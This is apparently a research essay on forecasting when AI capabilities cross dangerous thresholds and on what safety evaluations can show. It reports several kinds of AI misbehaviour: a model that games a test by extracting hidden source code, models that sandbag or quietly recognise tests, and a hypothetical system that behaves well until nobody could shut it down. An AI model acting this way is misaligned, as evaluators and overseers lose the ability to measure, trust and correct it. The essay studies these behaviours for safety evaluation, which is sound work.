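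If the threshold could be anywhere in a range, people grow more confident that they have crossed it as they near the far end. For the farmers who clear one point a year, the chance that they have crossed it is 50 per cent at 90 points and 91 per cent at 99. Guillouet and Martimort show that people then become less cautious, and that just before the end of the range they advance almost as fast as if they ignored the future. Guillouet and Martimort also expect scientific evidence that the threshold has been crossed to have a similar effect.

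Someone with the same prior and at the same level would do the opposite if they could detect a crossing immediately. Having come this far without detecting one, they would know that the threshold lay in the short stretch that remained. With the numbers above, they would go at about a tenth of the speed they would choose if they ignored the future.

This end-of-range effect may be tiny. In the example with two possible locations, it raises the speed just before 10 by about a millionth, because by then a long quiet period has almost ruled out a crossing at the start. The effect also depends on knowing where the range ends. When Guillouet and Martimort use a prior with no upper limit, caution fades gradually but never disappears. People who wrongly took 100 as the limit could abandon caution while the threshold was still ahead.

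### Living on borrowed time

Delay can also encourage risk for a simpler reason. In *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (2019), an earlier version of their work, Liski and Salanié point out that people who discount the future care less about harm that comes later. They describe the planner as living on "borrowed time".

The fraction α/(α + δ) gives the size of this effect. With an average delay of ten years and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the fraction is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, so a loss worth 50 points of land counts as 33. With an average delay of a hundred years, the same loss counts as only 8.

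Does this reasoning still hold for a catastrophe that ends everything people value? Liski and Salanié (2020), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, an earlier draft of the 2026 paper, consider a consumer who gets nothing at all after the catastrophe. If life is worth u a year, then losing all of it from today costs u/δ, and losing it after a delay costs

u/δ × α/(α + δ) = u/δ − u/(α + δ)

The reasoning holds formally, because the delay still reduces the loss. But the reduction is the value of the years before the catastrophe, so an average delay of ten years can never reduce the loss by more than ten years' worth. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the whole future is worth 20 years of present life, and the delay reduces the loss to about 13 years. At 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 1,000 years, and the delay reduces the loss to 990 years.

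The large effect at 5 per cent therefore comes mostly from treating the entire future as worth only 20 years. Rates that high are hard to defend for this kind of catastrophe. One common reason for discounting is that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them, but that is no reason to care less about whether they exist. A better reason is that something else might end everything first, but this would justify a 5 per cent rate only if the combined chance of that happening were about 5 per cent a year.

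The case for fatalism is also weaker when the stakes are this high. In the 2020 draft, a consumer who more strongly suspects having crossed the threshold goes further before stopping, because the expected loss from advancing shrinks in proportion to 1 − π, the probability of not having crossed. But if the loss is a million times the gain from a step, being 99 per cent sure of having crossed still leaves an expected loss of ten thousand times the gain. "It's probably too late anyway" would therefore be a good reason to continue only for someone far more than 99 per cent sure.

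### Where the models may not fit AI

A developer that has kept its model's weights private can still retreat by restricting access, just as the skater can turn back. Restricting access might also delay the harm, which would make retreat more attractive, but neither theoretical model includes this possibility. If the developer has published the weights, it is closer to Guillouet and Martimort's case. Even then, fatalism would be a mistake, because releasing a still more capable model could add to the harm.

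Both models also have a single decision-maker who controls the whole advance and knows its history. Each AI developer sees only part of what the others have done, and an outsider who looks only at public releases may miss the latest and least proven part of the advance.

Liski and Salanié mention a two-country example in which one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too. It is unclear whether AI companies would respond the same way, since a developer that continues might win the customers of one that stops.

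A further assumption is that the decision-maker knows the right prior and the average delay. Suppose instead that harm follows a crossing at a rate of either 0.1 or 0.01 a year, and that both are equally likely. The 20 per cent chance of having crossed then falls to 14 per cent after ten years without harm and to 9 per cent after thirty. If the rate were known to be 0.1, it would fall to 8 per cent and 1 per cent. The chance falls more slowly when the rate is uncertain because years without harm are partly evidence that the delay is long, rather than that the threshold has not been crossed. For AI, only a few incidents are available for estimating the delay.

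The people who decide may also be biased. Guillouet and Martimort (*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, 2026) consider officials who can see how far the advance has gone but hold biased beliefs, and find that this makes society worse off. A developer that profits from advancing has a motive to read too much into its own lack of incidents so far.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the delay doesn't depend on what the system does. Liski and Salanié make the delay independent of both the threshold and the stock, and say they do this to keep the mathematics manageable. This may be reasonable for an ice sheet, which has no control over when it melts. But a capable AI system that wanted to avoid being shut down might behave well until nobody could stop it, and attackers with a stolen model might prepare in secret for years. If harm were certain not to appear in the first ten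 years after a crossing, ten years without harm would leave the 20 per cent chance unchanged.

For accidents and clumsy misuse, the dependence may also make a quiet year of heavy use better evidence of safety than the formula suggests. A flaw that any user could stumble on will probably surface much sooner in a model with a hundred million users than in one with a thousand.

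## Can a dangerous capability be forecast before a model has it?

If a crossing can go unnoticed for years, it would help to know what the next model will be able to do before anyone trains it. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text. Their average error at this, called the pretraining loss, is fairly predictable because it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. It is much harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

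### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Adding three-digit numbers is a well-known example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

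People can therefore easily conclude too early that a type of model won't gain an ability. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test that asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about eight times the training computation, did better than guessing.

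In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent, the model gets all of them right with probability

p^L

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong steps |
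|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As a model's accuracy on each step improves, the number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the chance of getting every step right stays near zero until accuracy is high and then rises sharply. A small test makes this rise look even more sudden. If each question takes many steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will probably answer none of 100 questions correctly, so it will seem to lack an ability that it partly has.

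Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of those abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

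The improvement in the addition example looks less sudden when measured per digit. If all three digits have to be right, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent accuracy per digit. The last jump also spans a thirteenfold increase in model size, with no model in between.

But a better way of scoring a dangerous ability doesn't make it less dangerous. If an attack only works when all ten of its steps succeed, what matters to the victim is the chance of all ten succeeding, which rises eightfold as accuracy per step goes from 0.8 to 0.99. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) similarly points out that the measure people care about may be inherently all-or-nothing.

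Evaluators could forecast such a jump by measuring the error rate on each step. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the error rate per step halves with each new model, from 20 per cent to 10, 5 and 2.5. The chance of completing the attack then rises from 11 per cent to 35, 60 and 78. Someone who had measured the first two error rates could have predicted the rest. They would also need to know how much room the real task leaves for mistakes. If an attacker can try each step twice, the first model's success rate per step rises from 80 per cent to 96, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11 per cent to 66.

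However, scoring does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact scoring can hide gradual gains, but noted that jumps also occur on many tests where the model only chooses between options. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability a model gives to the right answer. This probability can rise gradually, but it stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

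Luck may explain some of the disagreement. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only their random starting points. Near the size where the ability usually appears, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A developer usually trains a frontier model of a given size only once. If 30 per cent of such runs would produce a dangerous ability, the developer has a 70 per cent chance of not seeing it, and the next run at the same size could still produce it.

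The latest review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a real change in how a model works internally. Finer scoring is therefore always worth trying, but it may not give any warning.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

Snell and colleagues developed a way to forecast an ability when every existing model scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models. They used this finding to make a forecast in three steps.

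They first fine-tuned copies of weak models on different amounts of data and tested them. They then described each set of results with a line that is flat until some point and climbs afterwards:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, E is the pretraining loss at which the ability starts to appear, and A is how steeply the score climbs as the loss falls further. Finally, they fitted a curve to how E depends on the number of examples D,

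E = k(log D)^α + C

and followed it down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. The result is a prediction of the loss at which a future model will have the ability without any fine-tuning.

They tested this on existing models, using versions with 3 billion weights to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion would start to do better than chance. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual point. They then left out the more capable small models. For two of the tests, a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems, they could still predict the ability from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power. For the other two, they needed about half. Predictions from weaker models failed.

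Such forecasts give a modest lead time. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the computation used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a forecast that reaches four times the current computation gives about a year and a half of warning, and one that reaches twice the current computation gives about nine months. The warning would be shorter if developers also found more efficient methods.

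An error of 0.1 nats also corresponds to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to a hard programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion weights, solved almost nothing. They predicted that the ability would appear after the loss fell by another 0.15 nats, which they converted to a model of about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta never trained such a model. But if a drop of 0.15 nats corresponds to a model nearly five times as large, a drop of 0.1 nats corresponds to one nearly three times as large.

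The method has a further drawback for dangerous abilities, because someone has to collect examples of the dangerous task and train models to do it, which creates some of the ability that the forecast is supposed to warn about. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning will work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. However, if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the fine-tuned result is the relevant one, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it too, and there is no need to extrapolate to an unmodified model.

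### What small experiments can show

Training a very small model costs little, so it would be convenient if small models showed what large ones will do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, asked how far this works. They fitted the usual formula for pretraining loss,

loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of weights, d is the amount of data, ε is the loss that no amount of either would remove, and the other letters are constants to estimate. They used models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked the result on models of up to 268 million.

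Whether the formula worked depended mostly on how carefully the training settings were chosen, such as how much the weights change at each step. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size showed no visible pattern. With 64, the pattern was clear but imprecise, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, which may be why other researchers had concluded that small experiments are unreliable.

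Predicting much larger models is harder, because small errors grow with distance. Suppose c is the computation used, relative to some starting amount. Two curves that might fit the same data are

1.5 + 2.0c^(−0.1) and 1.8 + 1.7c^(−0.12)

They differ by less than 0.02 from c = 1 to c = 100, so only very precise measurements could tell them apart there. At c = 1,000,000, they differ by 0.12, which is more than the error that Snell and colleagues allowed in a successful forecast. Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated their fit on different samples of training runs. The estimates agreed near the data, but ε varied widely.

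Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model can do. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. They accept that small experiments can be a poor guide to large models when the data change. This is a serious limitation for forecasting danger, because developers routinely change their training data from one model to the next. A developer that added a large collection of computer security material might get a model that is much better at hacking but has the same loss. Lourie and colleagues also cite a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably with scale.

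### A warning during training

A forecast could also come during training, when the developer can still stop. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The models differed only in their random starting points. To do this task, a model first develops a component that looks back at the previous token, and Howe used that component as a warning that the copying ability was coming.

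The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The component appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 per cent of the training, and runs that developed the component early almost always developed the ability early too. Howe used half of the runs to set a prediction window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared inside the window in all 15 of the others. The same rule, fixed in advance, then worked in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. Pretraining loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps of notice.

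A good warning must also avoid false alarms. Howe trained models that could never learn the ability, because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers, and the warning did not go off. But in another artificial language, where looking back at the previous token is useful in itself, it went off in all ten runs in which the ability was impossible. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring some improvement in the model's behaviour.

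The 975-step lead did not stay fixed when the training settings changed. For example, halving the size of each training step more than doubled the gap. But the ratio stayed fairly constant, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the component appeared. If the component appears at step 5,000, the ability should appear at around step 5,950. This revised rule passed its own test in all five runs.

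These results are encouraging but narrow. They come from one author, concern one ability, and use models with at most two layers, apart from some checks on larger public models. Howe states that their use for frontier models is "not established". Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, and frontier developers don't have spare models in which they have blocked the ability. Howe also tried a general signal that, like critical slowing down, requires no knowledge of the mechanism. In separate experiments it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then raised false alarms in new runs. If the method did carry over to a frontier model, 15 per cent of a three-month training run would be about two weeks.

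### Extrapolating test scores

Most forecasts of frontier models extend a trend in test scores and use no information about how the models work. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of doing this on 38 models with known scores. They fitted each method to the older models and used it to predict the scores of the newer ones.

Predicting test scores from a curve of scores against release dates had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using the amount of training computation instead of the date was about as accurate, with an error of 11.9 points. Predicting a measure of general ability first, and then the test score from that measure, worked better. The error was 8.2 points when the measure was a summary of the model's scores on other tests, and 9.5 points when it was a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. Some of these predictions looked only two months ahead,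 so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts over several years would be.

Pimpale and colleagues chose the preference rating because it was available for nearly all frontier models, and in February 2025 they forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they expected 54 per cent from agents with a simple scaffold and 87 per cent from agents with the best ones. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they expected 55 and 66 per cent. These gaps come from elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Their own simple scaffold got 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified from a model that someone else had got to 62 per cent. They expected agents with the best scaffolds to reach 90 per cent around March 2026, and agents with simple ones to reach it nearly two years later, in January 2028.

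The forecast of 87 per cent was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and scores were still close to that in January. According to The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's problems in early 2026 and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions, and that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. With about 82 faulty problems out of 500, a model that always wrote correct code might still have failed up to 16 per cent of the time. A score above 84 per cent would then partly reflect memorisation, so even an accurate forecast of the score could be wrong about the model's ability.

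The forecasts also become less precise further ahead. For RE-Bench, which tests research on AI itself, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, but their 95 per cent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They fitted their curves mostly to models from before developers started training models to reason at length, and warned that this could make the forecasts too conservative.

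### How long a task can a model complete?

Scores on a fixed test stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. METR instead tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. The time horizon has no upper limit, so in principle METR can keep tracking the trend as long as someone can supply longer tasks.

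METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to its success on tasks of length t:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t = h, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.6, the model has a 65 per cent chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 35 per cent chance on two-hour tasks.

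The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For the same model, the 80 per cent horizon is 12 minutes, the 99 per cent horizon is 18 seconds, and the 1 per cent horizon is about 200 hours. The curve is least reliable at such extremes, but the horizon clearly shortens as the required success rate rises. The 50 per cent horizon overstates the danger from someone who gets only one attempt at an attack and so needs a reliable model. It understates the danger from someone who can make a hundred attempts unnoticed, since even a 1 per cent success rate gives them a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

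METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of about 196 days using models released since 2019, 131 days using those since 2023, and 89 days using those since 2024.

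The choice between these estimates of doubling time affects a forecast much more than small measurement errors do. In March 2026 METR corrected a fault in its method that had made some recent horizons up to 20 per cent too long, which is about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. Going from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 to one of 167 hours, or a month of work for a person, would take 3.4 doublings. Models would reach 167 hours around January 2027 if horizons double every 89 days, and around January 2028 if they double every 196 days.

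Sixteen hours is also about as far as METR can measure. In May 2026, it put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks give unreliable results beyond that point. Its measurements of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, conflict. Extending the scale will be slow and expensive, because METR would have to time people on tasks that take weeks. For now, nobody can tell from these measurements whether the trend has continued, accelerated or slowed.

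### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute has a test that comes closer to measuring a specific danger. It has an agent attack a simulated company network and counts how many of the 32 steps in a complete attack the agent finishes. A leading model at first averaged 16 steps. In later tests, agents completed all 32 in three of ten runs, and then in six of ten.

An agent that averaged 16 of the 32 steps was much more than halfway to being able to complete the attack. If each step has the same chance of success and a run ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95 per cent per step. Finishing three runs in ten requires 96 per cent, and finishing six in ten requires 98. These figures are only rough, because the real steps surely differ in difficulty and agents can often recover from a mistake. Still, it is worth counting steps, because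 a test that recorded only complete attacks would have missed most of the progress towards one.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate of 26 to 88 per cent, so some of the apparent improvement could be chance. The change from partial to complete attacks is stronger evidence of improvement than the rise from three successes to six.

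The institute has also estimated how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. It first put the doubling time at eight months and later at 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026, reports that newer models then did better than even the faster trend implied. The first estimate implies that tasks become 2.8 times as long within a year, while the second implies 5.9 times. The institute used the best data it had for both estimates, so the error was probably not due to carelessness. With only a few leading models to fit, a trend can change before there is enough evidence to show it.

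### From a score to a point of no return

All of these methods forecast a score, or the date at which a model will reach it. They cannot show which score makes irreversible harm possible, because that also depends on attackers and defences. In estimating when a model will become dangerous, uncertainty about this threshold can easily be larger than uncertainty about the forecast score.

Suppose irreversible harm becomes possible at a time horizon somewhere between 16 and 4,096 hours, a range of eight doublings, and each doubling is equally likely to contain the threshold. If horizons double every four months, the crossing could come at any time in a 32-month period, with a standard deviation of 9.2 months. If forecasts of the horizon are also off by about three months, the total standard deviation rises only to 9.7 months, so perfect forecasts would reduce it by about 5%. Narrowing the possible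 thresholds to four doublings would reduce it to 5.5 months, even with the imperfect forecasts.

Research on how attacks succeed and how well defences hold up could therefore help us estimate when a capability will become dangerous more than better trend lines would. This research would have to be ongoing because the danger threshold changes as attacks and defences improve.

Forecasts are more useful for a capability threshold, because someone has already chosen the score that marks it. A developer can use them to have safeguards ready before a model reaches that score. If the score is three doublings away and the safeguards take a year to build, a doubling time of eight months leaves a year to spare, while one of 4.7 months leaves about two months.

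## Can tests show which side of a threshold a model is on?

A developer that has chosen a capability threshold still has to find out whether a finished model has reached it. A single run can be enough to show that a model has an ability. If an agent breaks into a test network once without help, that shows it can, even if its other attempts fail. Ruling out the ability is much harder, since a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

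### What a failed test has to assume

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could rule out dangerous hacking skill. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template uses an inability argument, which is meant to show that a model could not do the harm even without safeguards.

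The argument starts from the least demanding ways a model could help an attacker. For example, a model might let someone with no technical training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. The developer then picks tasks that need the same skills as the easiest attacks, decides how to run them, and checks that the results stay below the apprentice's level.

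For poor results to show that the model is below the threshold, four premises have to hold:

- the test stands for the threat;
- the testers' elicitation was adequate;
- the model did its best;
- no tool or training that people add later will improve the model enough to matter.

Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, independently of the others, can be only 66 per cent sure that all four are true. If any of them is false, the model may still be harmless, but the test no longer shows that it is.

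In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The company reasoned that a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to do so, and Gemini did poorly on tests of these skills. The conclusion therefore depends on whether these were the right skills to test. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses the term "indirect inability argument" for this kind of case, in which the developer tests for skills it believes the harm requires instead of testing for the harm itself.

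In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) doubt that severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. Privileged access and the failure of ordinary checks were enough. Barrett and colleagues judge that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini lacks these skills on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's case, argues that there is good reason to drop the inability argument and rely on safeguards instead.

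### What a hundred failures show

Even if all four premises hold, a test is only a sample. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)^n

A model with a true success rate of 2.95 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of failing 100 tries in a row. So a model that fails all 100 could still have a true success rate of about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After n straight failures, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 failures to lower the bound to one in a thousand and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million.

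At a success rate of 3 per cent, which is close to the worst case consistent with the test, an attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 tries. Someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely would, even after seeing the model fail every try in the test, still put that chance at about 50 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. A model that fails a hundred times with one badly written prompt may still succeed with a better one.

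### From a small test to heavy use

Testers can learn more from the same number of failures by measuring how close each one came to success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for behaviour a model rarely shows, such as giving a harmful answer its developer trained it to refuse. A query that gets only refusals in a small test may still have a one in ten thousand chance of getting the harmful answer. They usually calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each token, so they don't have to wait for the answer to appear.

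Let Q(n) be the level of risk that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the risk of the worst query among n. Jones and colleagues find that, when n is large,

−log Q(n) = K × n^(−c)

where K and c are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the worst query in 10 has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting the harmful answer, and the worst in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability halves, from −8 to −4, as the number of queries grows tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance, the worst in 10,000 has a 1 in 10 chance, and the worst in 100,000 has about a 1 in 3 chance. A test that ran each of the 100 queries once would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

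Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst misuse risk across 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the actual figure 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider set of tests, their forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a chosen level of risk.

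A factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers, but attackers won't, because they change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries. They studied short answers and multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the same curve would describe an attack that takes an agent many hours.

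### How much more could someone get out of the model?

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model shows in a test and the ability people could get it to show. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that when people make a claim about a model's ability without saying how testers elicited it, the claim is really about one way of testing.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured part of this gap by letting models work for longer and submit more than one answer. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that already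 allows a large budget, nearly doubling that budget added only 0.3 points.

On a set of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On the 32-step network attack described earlier, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. These results show the minimum a model can do, but they don't establish a limit on what it could do with a larger token budget.

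A score that stops rising is better evidence that the testers have drawn out most of the model's ability. But a score can also stop rising because the test cuts the model off or gives it poor tools, so McFadyen and colleagues warn against treating every plateau as the model's limit. They also find that newer models generally score higher at large budgets. A developer that keeps testing on the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

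Test scores also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. People who break into computers can see whether each attempt worked, so a hacking test that withholds this feedback could make a model look safer than it is.

### Did the model do its best?

Leading models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether records came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the four open models in the study would correctly identify the test about four times in five. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that researchers found internal signs of test recognition on about 26 per cent of the problems in one software test, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

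Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each session whether they had been in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 per cent of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5 per cent. Yet Opus 4.5 brought up the subject unprompted in 11 per cent of sessions, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3 per cent.

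A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it, and might equally try harder. But deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, could be difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify those. The second team classified one of the five correctly, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

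Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full ability of every underperforming model. It also improved some of the honest models, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. This matters less for ruling out an ability, because testers only need to know how well a model does after the training, not whether it was underperforming before. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own may be harder to restore to full ability than one trained to underperform. Testers also need a correct example, and may not have one for an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

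### How long does the result last?

Someone may improve a model long after the test. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert level, any model the company develops before the next regular test will stay below the capability threshold. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that developers are trying to give models some of the skills that they lack according to the safety case, because models that are aware of their situation are more useful. The researchers want each safety case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

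Goemans and colleagues note that the safety case for a published model may need more foresight, because nobody can take back the weights. It has to cover every tool and training method that people might invent while the model is still worth using.

The evidence needed also depends on how much risk the developer will accept, and developers say little about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25 per cent for defining the risk they would tolerate. Unless a company states that level of risk, outsiders can't tell whether a hundred failures are enough evidence or the company needed a million.

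### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testers can measure the threat more directly by having people attempt something like the real work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

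The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the 95 per cent interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small because the work was harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

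Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a single typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.3 times as likely to succeed at the core sequence as a whole (0.69 to 2.35). Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes.

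Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, such as AI making novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task. It can't show that the effect is zero, or that a smaller effect would be harmless if many people tried. The trial was also only partly realistic, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks.

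Elicitation is the weaker premise here, because participants had four hours of training in using AI and 40 per cent of those with access to it never uploaded an image for it to analyse. The results may fairly reflect how much AI helped novices in mid-2025, but Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate. More practised users with newer models could get more help.

### Three readings of one model

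A success can mislead as well, if the model didn't do what the test was meant to measure. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depends mostly on what METR does with these runs:

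| How METR treats detected cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model's ability because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Excluding attempts that involve cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a long horizon.

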